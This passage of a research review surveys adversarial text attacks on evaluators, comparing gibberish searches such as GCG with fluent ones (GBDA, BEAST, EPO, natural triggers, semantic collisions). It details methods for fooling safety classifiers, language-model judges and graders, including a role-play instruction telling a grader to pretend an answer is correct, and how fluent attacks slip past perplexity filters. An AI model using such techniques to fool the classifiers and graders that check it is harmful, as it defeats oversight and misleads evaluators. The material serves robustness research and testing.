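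ADAPT, the method Cardoso and colleagues developed, reduces these problems in two ways. It starts with almost no penalty and raises the weight along an S-shaped curve, so the early search is nearly unconstrained. It also lets the tester set a threshold. Text below the threshold incurs no penalty, and above it the penalty grows with the excess, so the threshold works much like a cap but still provides a gradient. In the example, a threshold of 7 leaves "thanks" with its full gain of 1.2 and "]]>" with 2.6 − 5λ, so the search selects "thanks" at any weight above 0.28.

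A cap needs only a forward pass of the language model on each candidate, so the two models can use different vocabularies. Its main drawback is that it can keep the search from reaching good texts. Thompson and colleagues describe a word made of two tokens, where changing either token alone ruins the fluency but changing both would improve the text. If the cap applies at every step, a search that changes one token at a time can't reach the better text. To avoid this, the tester can loosen the cap early in the search, or allow insertions and deletions.

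A cap is the better choice when the tester has a definite standard of fluency. Thompson and colleagues based their cap on text from the Pile, a large collection used for training language models. Excerpts of 12 tokens had an average negative log-probability per token of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they treated anything below 6, about two standard deviations above the mean, as within that distribution. A cap of 6 corresponds to a perplexity of about 400, which would be very high for a long document. The first few words of any text are hard to predict because they have little context, so a cap should be based on texts of the same length as the attack.

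### Letting a language model propose the text

Another option is to try only tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. BEAST, a method that Cardoso and colleagues used for comparison, builds a text from left to right with a beam search, extending each partial text with likely next tokens. It needs no gradient, so it suits a tester who can see only the evaluator's scores. In Cardoso and colleagues' experiments, the target was an activation inside the language model, so one forward pass gave both the activation and the next-token probabilities. A tester with a separate evaluator has to run both models.

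BEAST found a stronger activation than GCG for 43.6% of the 486 features. GCG did better on features in the early layers and BEAST did better on those in the last layers, so it may be worth running both.

A search that only adds tokens at the end can't revise earlier ones. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds only to the word "foo". Such a search would end in "foo foo foo", when improving the words before a single "foo" might work better. ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle, although a token that follows naturally from the words before it may clash with the words after it. A search that considers too few tokens also misses good candidates. If the language model proposed only its two most likely tokens in the example, the search would find "good" and never score "thanks".

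A tester can restrict the search further by using a text generator such as an autoencoder, which compresses a text into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, and turns such lists back into text. The tester searches this latent space for points whose decoded text scores well. If the generator is good, nearly every point decodes into something resembling its training data, so the search doesn't need a separate fluency term. The natural-trigger attacks on classifiers in the next section work this way.

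This approach takes a lot of work up front, because someone has to train a generator for the right kind of text. The search can then find only text the generator can write. Decoding also involves choosing discrete tokens, so the tester must either use a relaxation to pass gradients through it or decode and score many nearby points. The approach suits a tester who wants many short, natural texts of a known kind, but it is a poor way to estimate the highest score that fluent text can reach.

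### GBDA

The previous section mentioned the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) for its failures to find exact target strings. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for a different task, editing a text so that a classifier gets it wrong, while keeping the text fluent and close to the original. GBDA applies penalties to mixtures of tokens.

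For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, GBDA stores the numbers used by the Gumbel-softmax method, called logits, in an $n \times V$ matrix, $\Theta$, with one row for each position. To start the search close to the original text, it sets the original token's logit in each row to 12 or 15 and every other logit to 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% for a logit of 12, or 99% for a logit of 15.

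At each step, GBDA draws ten Gumbel-softmax samples $\tilde\pi$ and uses gradient descent on $\Theta$ to reduce the average of

$$\ell(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi).$$

The first term measures how far the classifier is from making a mistake. If $\phi_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $\phi_k$ are those of the other classes, then

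$$\ell = \max\big(\phi_y - \max_{k\neq y}\phi_k + \kappa,\ 0\big).$$

If the correct class has a logit of 4, the strongest wrong class has a logit of 1, and $\kappa$ is 5, the loss is 8. It reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 5. After that, the search can improve only the other two terms, so it doesn't keep reducing fluency to widen the lead.

The second term is a soft version of the log perplexity:

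$$\text{NLL}(\tilde\pi) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\tilde\pi_{i,v}\,\log p(v \mid \tilde\pi_1 \dots \tilde\pi_{i-1}).$$

The fluency term takes a weighted average of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in each mixture. A position split evenly between "good" and "thanks" would contribute 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 6.0 = 3.75. When every position has all its weight on one token, the term equals the text's ordinary negative log-probability. Otherwise it is an approximation, partly because the language model wasn't trained on mixtures of embeddings. BERT, one of the networks Guo and colleagues attacked, fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so they trained a separate language model with BERT's vocabulary to compute this term.

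The third term keeps the meaning close to the original. It is 1 minus BERTScore, a similarity measure based on the network's internal vectors for each token, which depend on the surrounding words. BERTScore matches each token in the original to the most similar token in the new text, then averages these similarities, giving rare words more weight. Guo and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ to 1 and used held-out data to choose $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ between 20 and 200.

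After 100 iterations, GBDA draws real tokens from the final distributions. These can be less effective than the mixtures used during the search, so the attacker draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first success. A tester could also discard unnatural texts at this stage, which would add a hard constraint to the soft ones, but Guo and colleagues did not.

On 1,000 test texts from each dataset, GBDA reduced the accuracy of BERT classifiers from 95.1% to 2.5% on news topics and from 93.0% to 3.0% on film reviews. Attacking each text took about 20 seconds. The attack also transferred from a GPT-2 classifier to the BERT news classifier, whose accuracy fell to 8.8% when the researchers optimised distributions against GPT-2 and drew up to 1,000 samples per text. A lower similarity weight let the edits depart further from the original text, and these edits transferred better.

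Guo and colleagues compare the search with and without the fluency term on a news item about the European Commission and talks with Turkey. With the term, the search replaced "European Commission" with "eurozone Union" and the second mention of "Turkey" with "Barcelona", and the predicted topic changed from world news to business. Without it, the edited text contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations".

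The similarity term was less successful at preserving meaning. In one example, the classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In a sentence about pesticide concentration, the search changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the prediction changed from contradiction to entailment. The edit removed "no", the word that made the sentences contradict each other, so the original label probably no longer applies.

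A later test also found GBDA less reliable. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran it against a public BERT classifier for the same news dataset. It succeeded on only 42% of texts, whereas Guo and colleagues' figures imply a success rate of about 97%. Their tuning may explain part of the difference, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues used default settings. On a dataset of sentence pairs, GBDA still succeeded 98% of the time. GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, which also limits how natural its edits can be.

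### A realism loss, and a classifier that was too easy to fool

*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) uses a similar penalty with a longer chain of models, to find prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe responses. The prompt is a mixture of tokens, the language model writes a response, and a safety classifier scores the response. The gradient runs from the classifier back through the language model to the prompt. The penalty, called the realism loss, is essentially GBDA's soft perplexity term applied to the prompt.

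The realism loss reduced the prompts' average log perplexity from 11.18 to 7.94, compared with 4.56 for prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot. Two of the researchers rated 50 prompts from each method for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.73 to 2.29. Most of the prompts still had faults such as repeated words or words run together.

The search aimed for realistic prompts and a lower safety score from the classifier, but it sometimes lowered the score without making the response unsafe. Because the classifier received the prompt as context, an offensive prompt could be enough to make it label a harmless response unsafe. To address this, Wichers and colleagues included a variant in which the classifier received the word "Hi" instead of the real prompt, so only the response could affect its score. They also evaluated every variant with a separate, larger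 classifier that the search had never used.

Success rates were lower under the second, larger classifier, especially without the realism loss. In that case, 71% of the 200 attempts gave a distinct, successful prompt according to the classifier used in the search. The rate fell to 33% when the larger classifier was given both prompt and response, and to 12% when it was given only the response. With the realism loss, the corresponding figures were 94%, 86% and 62%.

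The penalty raised the success rate here, whereas heavier penalties lowered the activation in Cardoso and colleagues' experiments. Wichers and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied prompts. They counted only distinct prompts, and the plain search produced prompts that were more alike. They also tuned each variant's settings separately, which makes it harder to isolate the penalty's effect.

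Wichers and colleagues tried to exclude harmless responses that the first classifier labels unsafe. Someone testing evaluators would look for these responses, because they are errors in that classifier's judgment. The second classifier helps to find them, although it too can be wrong.

A realism loss doesn't control which language the text is in. Half of the prompts found with the realism loss were in German, and Wichers and colleagues suspect this was because the classifier was less reliable in German than in English. They translated responses into English before the final judgment, and in some runs they removed German tokens from the search's vocabulary. A tester who wants fluent English should add a restricted vocabulary or a language check to the perplexity term.

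Another variant changed the weights of a language model that writes the prompts, rather than the prompts themselves. A second penalty kept the weights close to their original values. These prompts were more coherent, with an average rating of 2.89, but they were all in German and only about 20% succeeded according to the larger classifier. Training the model took about 20 minutes, compared with 3 to 5 minutes for a single direct search, but generating more prompts then took almost no time, so this variant makes sense for a tester who needs many examples. Reinforcement learning, which a later section covers, also changes the weights of a prompt-writing model, but it needs only the score and not its gradient.

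### The curve of score against fluency

The measured gap between gibberish and fluent text depends on how strict the fluency constraint is. In the "fine" example, a cap at −7 gives a gap of 2.6 − 1.2 = 1.4. With a cap at −5, the best permitted token is "good", and the gap is 2.6 − 0.9 = 1.7. Neither cap is more correct, so a tester who reports only one gap has made an arbitrary choice, and readers can't work out the other gap from it.

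Reporting the best score at each level of fluency is more informative. In the example, the best gain is 0.9 for any cap between −1.5 and −6, then rises to 1.2 at −6 and 2.6 at −12. Readers can then apply their own standard of fluency and see whether the gap depends on it.

Thompson and colleagues' Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) traces such a curve in a single run. It extends GCG by using eight penalty weights, spaced between 0.1 and 10, and keeping one text for each. They used several weights because the right one varied considerably between targets. At every step, EPO creates 32 variants of each text, each with one token changed. It then keeps the best of the 256 variants for each weight, regardless of which text it came from. Every 30 steps, it discards all but one of the texts and rebuilds the set from that one, which helps it leave local optima.

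In one experiment, researchers searched for 12-token prompts that did not contain the word "dog" but would make a language model predict it next. The score was the logit of "dog" minus that of the next most likely token. At a perplexity of 72, the best prompt scored −1.58 and began "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle". At 208, a prompt beginning "canine not running" scored 3.24. At 18,840, the best score was 4.62. Raising the perplexity from 72 to 208 gained 4.8 points, while raising it another ninetyfold gained only 1.4. Text that was only slightly unusual could achieve much of the score, which comparing only the lowest and highest perplexities would not have shown.

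Since EPO selects by weighted sums, it can discard texts like "thanks" in the example. The tester can recover them by storing every text that the search scores and then taking the best-scoring text below each perplexity limit. This requires no extra scoring, because the search has already computed each text's score and perplexity.

A single run of EPO can give a misleading curve, so the final curve should combine many runs. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron, each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. For text with an average negative log-probability below 5, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6.

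The gibberish score probably needs separate runs, because taking it from EPO could understate the gap between gibberish and fluent text. In Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, GCG reached a stronger activation than EPO for 63.2% of features. EPO's texts tended to become minor variations of one another, while GCG optimised six prompts independently.

Searching a large collection of real text is a useful check on the fluent end of the curve. Thompson and colleagues measured how strongly text could push a language model's internal state in randomly chosen directions. Without a fluency limit, EPO beat the best excerpts from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they limited EPO to text with an average negative log-probability below 6, the excerpts did slightly better. If existing text outscores the fluent search, the curve is too low at that point and the measured gap is too large.

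### Low perplexity without readable text

A language model that measures fluency is also a text evaluator, so a search can find its errors too and produce text that has low perplexity but reads as nonsense.

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) attacks Sentinel, a model that reads an English text and predicts how well it will translate. The first phase uses a search like GCG's to lower the predicted quality, while penalizing text that a classifier judges ungrammatical. The second phase no longer uses Sentinel and only lowers the text's perplexity under the 72-billion-parameter language model Qwen 2.5. In one example, a sentence about the Iraq Study Group first became "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today" and finally "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

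That example ended well, but many others did not. The final texts had an average perplexity of 68.5, almost the same as the originals' 69.3, but human raters gave them only 2.4 out of 5 for grammar and 2.8 for plausibility, compared with 4.0 and 4.4 for the originals. One text mentioned methods that "will not mince to people" with diabetes, and another a "lifetime manufacturer joist". The raters saw versions of only 25 originals, but the differences are well outside the margins of error.

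Kalikman and colleagues also tried a variant that swapped whole words, using a list of about 10,000. This rules out fragments such as "frontd", but not phrases such as "it was my cable to assist you". The resulting texts had a much higher average perplexity, 224.9, but the raters scored them slightly better, at 2.9 for grammar and 3.0 for plausibility. Perplexity ranked the two methods in the opposite order from the raters, probably because the first method had optimised it directly.

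Perplexity is more informative when measured with a language model that the search has not used. In the two-phase method, Qwen both guided the second phase and scored its output, so low perplexity was to be expected. A tester can include several language models in the constraint and keep another for the final measurement. The models may still share errors, since most language models are trained on similar text.

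A larger language model may also be harder to exploit. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models led to more understandable text, but these models need more compute. The second phase of Kalikman and colleagues' method took about 191 GPU-hours for 350 texts, or about 33 GPU-minutes each. The first phase took about 10 GPU-hours for twice as many texts.

Repetition needs a separate penalty. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model assigns high probability to another copy, so each further copy lowers the average negative log-likelihood per token. Suppose a strange phrase of four tokens has a negative log-likelihood of 5 nats per token the first time and 0.1 nats per token in each of nine repeats. The total for the 40 tokens is 23.6 nats, an average of 0.59, so the perplexity is 1.8. A repetition penalty subtracts from the objective whenever a sequence of tokens recurs.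 It should apply to sequences of several tokens, because ordinary prose often repeats single words such as "the".

A long text can also hide a short stretch of gibberish. Replacing "fine" with "]]>" lowers a text's total log-probability by 10. This multiplies the perplexity of a 10-token text by 2.7, but raises that of a 200-token text by only about 5%. Results from Charmer, an attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that edits single characters, are consistent with this. On long news items, it made 3.7 edits on average, and the edited texts had an average perplexity of 161. On much shorter sentences, it made 1.1 edits on average, and the average perplexity was 999, although the original texts may also have differed in perplexity. Measuring perplexity over short windows and capping the worst window makes such gibberish harder to hide.

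### High perplexity in readable text

A limit on perplexity can also reject text that any reader would understand. Using GPT-2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". A limit of 500 would accept the change from "good" to "bad", which reverses the meaning, but reject the harmless typo. They therefore warn against using perplexity to judge whether an edit is imperceptible.

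An attack based on typos is fluent in that people can read it, but a language model assigns it a low probability. A tester who cares about what people might write should allow for such errors, for example by limiting the number of changed characters instead of the perplexity.

Human raters can judge both readability and meaning, but they need separate questions for each. Kalikman and colleagues asked how grammatical a text was and how likely it was to appear in real online content. The answers would not show whether an edit had reversed a review's verdict. Raters are too slow to judge every candidate in a search, but they can judge the texts that define the final curve. If readable texts have high perplexity, or nonsense has low perplexity, the tester can redraw the curve using human ratings to measure fluency.

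## Comparing the two kinds of attack on text classifiers and matching models

Since 2020, several research groups have run both gibberish and fluent searches against the same evaluator, mostly a classifier or a model that judges whether two texts match. Gibberish usually does better, but its lead ranges from nothing to about 70 percentage points, depending partly on the task and partly on how the researchers ran the searches.

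### Triggers that work on any input

The attacks described so far mostly tailor a string to one input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) instead describes a search for short strings that cause a chosen error when placed in front of any input. The search starts from a neutral string such as "the the the". At each step, it attaches the current string to a batch of inputs, averages the gradient over them, and uses HotFlip's linear estimate to list promising replacements. A beam search then tries these replacements on the batch.

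One target was a small classifier of sentences from film reviews. Putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would be a trivial attack, so the researchers barred a list of sentiment words. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer phrases worked better. One word reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

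In natural language inference, a classifier labels a hypothesis as following from a premise (entailment), contradicting it, or neither (neutral). Adding one ordinary word, "nobody", to the front of the hypothesis cut one classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, so the classifier had apparently learned to use it as a shortcut. Wallace and colleagues confirmed this without any gradient search by testing words with a strong association, such as "no" and "tv". Each one reduced another classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs to below 4%.

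### Natural triggers of the same length

Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, searched for readable triggers in the latent space of an autoencoder. A random noise vector determines each phrase, and they adjusted this vector using the gradient of the classifier's loss, backpropagated through the decoder. They kept the vector within a fixed distance of its starting value because the decoder produces poor text from vectors farther away. After 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting vectors, they chose the trigger with the best combination of low classifier accuracy and low loss under GPT-2.

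They ran Wallace and colleagues' method on the same classifiers with the same vocabulary, again without listed sentiment words. They also gave it 256 random starts and the same selection rule, which made no difference to its results. These shared conditions make this one of the better-matched comparisons available. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent, with the natural trigger's result before the slash and the unrestricted trigger's after it. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

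| Inputs | No trigger | 3 words | 5 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0 | 43.0 / 18.9 | 25.9 / 10.7 | 27.0 / 15.5 |
| Negative reviews | 82.6 | 20.0 / 9.1 | 17.1 / 5.3 | 8.6 / 2.9 |
| Entailment | 89.8 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Neutral | 86.5 | 2.5 / 0.1 | 2.3 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 0.0 |
| Contradiction | 79.8 | 54.6 / 47.2 | 40.1 / 13.4 | 26.8 / 23.0 |

On film reviews, the unrestricted triggers lowered accuracy by 6 to 24 points more than the natural ones. The natural triggers had 66% to 93% of the unrestricted triggers' effect. For negative reviews, the natural triggers were "combined energy efficiency" (three words) and "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" (eight words). The unrestricted triggers of the same lengths were "vividly riveting soar" and "sunny vitality blessed lifetime lifetime counterparts without pitfalls".

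As that example shows, "natural" is a relative term. Crowd workers compared 450 pairs of triggers and rated the natural trigger as more natural in 78% of cases and the unrestricted one in 11%. When both were attached to a real input, the figures were 61% and 22%. But when workers judged texts one at a time, they accepted only 44% of the natural attacks as natural, along with 23% of the unrestricted attacks and 83% of real text. Automatic grammar checkers found a smaller difference. On the review triggers, one reported errors in 12.5% of words for the natural attack and 15.6% for the unrestricted one. A stricter standard of fluency would probably have made the gap larger.

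Choosing the more fluent candidates barely weakened the attack, however. When Song, Yu and colleagues dropped GPT-2 from the final selection, accuracy under the eight-word review triggers fell by less than one further point, while the triggers' perplexity rose from below 1,000 to about 7,000. In one set of 256 candidates, a trigger's GPT-2 loss had practically no correlation with its effect on accuracy. So fluent triggers seem to be weaker because the search is confined to phrases the decoder can generate, not because it favors the more fluent ones among them.

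### Triggers that change the right answer

The near-zero accuracies on entailment pairs are weak evidence that the model made mistakes, though they look like the most dramatic result in the table. Putting the natural trigger "he was jailed" in front of a hypothesis adds a claim that the premise doesn't support, so "entailment" is no longer the right label. The trigger "a man stabbed his son" has the same effect. Even the best of 256 random three-word phrases from the autoencoder, chosen without any gradient, reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.09%.

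Contradiction pairs are a fairer test, because adding another claim to a hypothesis that the premise already rules out can't make the combination true. Both attacks were least successful on these pairs.

Sentiment words cause a similar problem for film reviews. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) added two fluency constraints to Wallace and colleagues' search, a list of permitted part-of-speech patterns and a perplexity penalty. Their constrained three-word triggers reduced accuracy on positive reviews to as low as 4%, compared with 8.6% for the unconstrained search. On negative reviews, the figures were 12.1% and 9.3%. At face value, the fluency constraints barely weakened the attack.

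But these researchers allowed sentiment words, and the constrained search found "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A reader who saw those words before a favourable review might well call the whole text negative, or at least mixed. Even "bad bad bad" alone cut the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 38%. When Song, Yu and colleagues excluded listed sentiment words, they found gaps of 11 and 24 points at the same length. Their list missed at least one such word, "riveting", but it removed the easiest way for a readable trigger to succeed without exposing a model error.

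### Longer triggers and stronger searches

A fluent search has more word sequences to choose from when the trigger is longer, so the gap between the two kinds of attack might shrink with length. In Song, Yu and colleagues' results, the gap was smaller with eight-word triggers than with three-word triggers on all three cleaner classes. It fell from 24 to 11 points on positive reviews, from 11 to 6 on negative reviews, and from 7 to 4 on contradictions.

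Some of that decline is an artefact, because the search for unrestricted eight-word triggers most likely got stuck. For positive reviews and contradictions, it found triggers that were less effective than the five-word ones, even though padding a five-word trigger with three harmless words would probably preserve most of its effect. If each method is credited with its best trigger of up to eight words, the gaps are 15 points on positive reviews, 6 on negative reviews and 13 on contradictions. The gap is then smaller than at three words on reviews but larger on contradictions.

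The effect of a stronger search is also inconsistent. As a control, the same researchers picked the best of 256 random phrases from the autoencoder and the best of 256 random lists of words, without using gradients. At eight words, the gibberish lists did better by 2 points on positive reviews and 20 on negative reviews, while the natural phrases did better by 8 points on contradictions. Gradient search widened gibberish's lead to 11 points on positive reviews, narrowed it to 6 on negative reviews and put gibberish ahead by 4 on contradictions. Five classes and three lengths on two small networks are too few to support a general rule.

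### Unrelated texts that score as similar

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) provide another test in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, which attacks models that score how well two texts match. They searched for semantic collisions, which are texts unrelated to the input that the model scores as a match. To keep the texts unrelated, they removed the input's content words from the vocabulary, along with the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to the input. Neither the gibberish nor the readable text is a paraphrase of the input or a sensible reply to it, so the correct verdict is known in advance for both.

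They compared three searches of their own with one based on HotFlip:

- The aggressive search has no fluency constraint. It optimises a mixture of words at every position, then fixes real words from left to right with a beam search, and repeats both steps until the score stops rising.
- The regularised search adds a soft log-likelihood term like GBDA's. It also restricts part of the text, such as the second half, to very common words, whose repetition keeps perplexity low.
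- The natural search writes from left to right with a language model. At each position, it uses the gradient of the similarity score to adjust the language model's predictions, then ranks the likeliest words by a weighted sum of similarity and log-probability, with weights $1-\beta$ and $\beta$.

The attacks targeted models built on BERT and RoBERTa, and similar dialogue networks, which matched the best results of the time. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent.

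| Task and criterion | HotFlip | Aggressive | Regularised | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News paraphrases, score above 0.5 | 67.3 | 97.8 | 81.0 | 98.6 |
| Quora paraphrases, score above 0.5 | 54.8 | 97.3 | 91.1 | 88.8 |
| Search results, irrelevant article in top 10 | 0.0 | 49.9 | 20.6 | 12.3 |
| Chat replies, ranked first (model A) | 78.5 | 99.8 | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| Chat replies, ranked first (model B) | 73.1 | 99.4 | 90.7 | 86.6 |
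| News summaries, ranked first | 67.9 | 99.4 | 90.7 | 30.4 |

One input from the news data described what Legato's stockholders would receive in a takeover by EMC. The aggressive search produced a string beginning "moreover author elk telling assert honest", which BERT gave a 96.7% probability of being a paraphrase. The natural search produced a sentence beginning "she is also a member of the united states house of representatives", which BERT scored at 83.4%. Other natural collisions were hardly English. For "How can I slowly lose weight?", the search returned "be able that in less long time it", with a score of 80.2%.

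The aggressive search's success rate ranged from 1 point below the natural search's on news paraphrases to 69 points above it on summaries. The news figure is misleading because both methods were close to the maximum success rate. Aggressive collisions still scored higher on average, at 0.93 against 0.78 for natural ones and 0.87 for real paraphrases. When the researchers tried the collisions on another BERT model, trained with a different random seed, 64.5% of the aggressive ones worked but only 41.4% of the natural ones, perhaps because the aggressive ones' higher scores could fall further before they failed. None of either kind worked on a RoBERTa model.

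On chat replies, fluent text achieved most of the excess score. On model A, the real reply averaged 17.1, the natural collisions 22.2 and the aggressive collisions 23.8, so the natural collisions achieved about three quarters of the aggressive ones' lead over the real reply. On model B, they achieved almost nine tenths. On summaries, the natural collisions averaged only 0.37, well below the 0.51 of the real summary sentences. How much a fluency constraint weakens the attack evidently depends a great deal on the evaluator.

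A weak search can easily distort this comparison, as the HotFlip column shows. HotFlip also produces gibberish, but the natural search beat it on every task except summaries. A tester who used HotFlip as the only gibberish attack would have measured a negative gap on five of the six rows and might have concluded that a fluency constraint makes attacks stronger.

The comparison with the aggressive search is also uneven. On every task, the natural collisions were five tokens longer than the aggressive ones, and the regularised collisions were ten to thirty tokens longer. The extra length probably helped the constrained searches, so the gaps may be larger at equal length. The searches also used different numbers of iterations and candidate words, and the regularised search used a smaller beam on both paraphrase tasks.

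### What a perplexity filter removes

Fluent attacks matter partly because a simple filter can stop the others. Song, Rush and Shmatikov measured perplexity with GPT-2 and calculated how much real text a filter would discard if it were strict enough to catch 90% of the collisions. It would discard between 1.5% and 4.6% for HotFlip, depending on the task, and between 0% and 5.2% for the aggressive search. For the natural search, it would discard 94.9% on news paraphrases and 93.8% on chat. Even a filter that caught only 80% of the natural collisions would discard 89.2% and 86.5% of the real text, so filtering is useless against them on these two datasets.

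On the other datasets, the filter did better against natural collisions. Catching 90% of them would have meant rejecting 59.8% of real text on summaries, 20.5% on Quora questions and 13.7% on search results. The fluency weight $\beta$ may explain much of this. In the natural search it was 0.15 on chat and 0.05 on news paraphrases, but 0.02 on summaries, 0.015 on search results and zero on Quora questions. With a weight of zero, the language model influenced which words the search considered but not how it ranked them. The success rates in the natural-collision column of the earlier table therefore come from texts of quite different fluency. The weights are not strictly comparable, though, because each model's scores have their own scale.

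A text can pass the filter and still be unreadable. The regularised search produced strings such as "fat Ensure burner www Enhancement", followed by a long run of words like "of" and "to". To catch 90% of these strings, the filter would also have had to reject between 15.8% and 76.5% of real text. The strings are gibberish, and count as fluent attacks only if perplexity is the sole test.

Newer experiments have found the same contrast. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) attacked a search system on Quora questions. A perplexity filter easily detected documents generated with HotFlip but struggled to distinguish those generated with the paper's own method from genuine top results. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), language models wrote natural-sounding inputs that fooled other language models used as classifiers, and these inputs had about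 the same perplexity as clean data.

Human readers are harder to get past, and they can notice even a fluent inserted passage because it doesn't belong in the response. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 16 annotators who knew about the possible attacks reviewed responses meant to fool language-model judges. They flagged 97% of the responses that contained an inserted universal attack string, but they also flagged 96% to 100% of those with inserted appeals to authority or popular opinion, which are readable. When the attack instead steered how a model wrote the whole response, they flagged only 14%, about the same as the 12% they flagged among unaltered responses.

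### Classifiers built from language models

The comparisons so far used networks that are small by current standards. In *LinkPrompt*, Xu and Wang (2024) used RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in blanks, as a classifier. For example, the input might be a review followed by "It was" and a blank, and the label depends on whether "good" or "bad" is more probable in the blank. They ran one gradient-guided beam search with several fluency weights, including zero. Only the weight changes, which makes the comparison clean. With a weight of zero, the search found five-token triggers such as "Yourselves Share Skip Disable JavaScript". With higher weights, it found triggers such as "Related Articles Sega Console Controller".

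On all six tasks, at least one nonzero weight produced a more successful five-token trigger than a weight of zero. This is possible because the rule that an unrestricted search can always do at least as well applies only to the score being optimised. Xu and Wang searched for triggers that made the original RoBERTa fail at filling blanks in Wikipedia text, then tried them on classifiers fine-tuned from it. Their success rates therefore measure transfer, and a trigger with a lower score in the search may transfer better.

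Taking the best of several weights also favours the fluent attacks. Xu and Wang give the results for every weight in a further transfer test, on classifiers built from BERT, so this can be corrected for there. With five tokens, the average over the five nonzero weights beat a weight of zero on five of the six tasks, by between 0.5 and 9 points. With three tokens, a weight of zero beat every other weight on five of the six. Fluency therefore seems to help transfer in some settings and hurt it in others. The fluent triggers also read more like fragments of web pages than sentences, and Xu and Wang acknowledge that human evaluators found they lacked naturalness.

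In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested larger classifiers, built from language models with up to about 14 billion parameters, on tasks such as detecting spam and judging which of two responses is more harmless. They added either 10 tokens found by GCG or 25 tokens found by BEAST, which samples likely continuations from a small language model. They describe BEAST as the weaker attack, even though it added more tokens. On a sample of inputs, the BEAST texts passed a perplexity filter. Labels are not a serious problem here, because they are correct by construction in two of the tasks and the researchers checked samples by hand for the others.

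This is evidence that gibberish attacks work better than fluent ones on modern classifiers, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to fluency. GCG uses gradients and can revise any token, while BEAST uses only the score and can't revise tokens it has already chosen. Either difference could account for GCG's advantage. Howe and colleagues also found that success rose smoothly with the amount of computation used for an attack. The gap may therefore be quite different with more or less computation, and a fair comparison would plot the success of both attacks over a range of amounts.

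Few studies test both kinds of attack on such classifiers under matched conditions. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) attacks classifiers built from large language models with 10-token suffixes, either generated by GCG or made of random tokens. The paper leaves out attacks that rewrite the input, on the grounds that they would not be comparable with added suffixes. That is a fair reason to exclude free rewriting, but a fluent suffix of the same length would be comparable and a natural third condition.

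### A readable instruction against an optimised suffix

A language model can also act as an evaluator without a new output layer, by following an instruction to grade. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GradingAttack*, tested seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters as graders of students' answers on five datasets, mostly of mathematics problems. The gibberish attack was a 20-token suffix that GCG optimised for up to 500 iterations. The readable attack used no search, only a single handwritten passage telling the grader that it was in a role-playing game and had to pretend the answer was correct.

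Averaged over the five datasets, the readable passage succeeded in 45% of cases and the GCG suffix in 19%. The passage did better in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset, but much of the difference in the averages came from two models. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave the desired grade in 98% to 99.9% of cases after the role-play passage but in only 2% to 14% after the GCG suffix, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern. Without these two models, the averages are 30% for the passage and 23% for GCG.

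Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the Qwen results to these models' tendency to go along with role-play. If so, the passage exploits a different weakness from the earlier attacks. A classifier with a fixed output layer is not designed to follow instructions in its input, but a model that grades because it was instructed to may also follow a later instruction to grade differently. The passage's position also affected its success. In a test on problems from the Chinese university entrance examination, it succeeded in 49% of cases at the end of the whole grading prompt, but in 30% directly after the student's answer, where a student could actually have put it.

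The paper also reports that GCG has better "camouflage". This score is the square root of the attack's success rate, multiplied by a factor that rises steeply as the grader's overall accuracy after the attack approaches its accuracy before it. An attack can therefore score well largely because it usually fails. One that succeeds 5% of the time and leaves accuracy at 99% of its original value scores 0.72, while one that succeeds 60% of the time and lowers accuracy to 80% of its original value scores 0.62. The score doesn't measure whether the text looks natural, and anyone who read the graded work would spot a GCG suffix at once.

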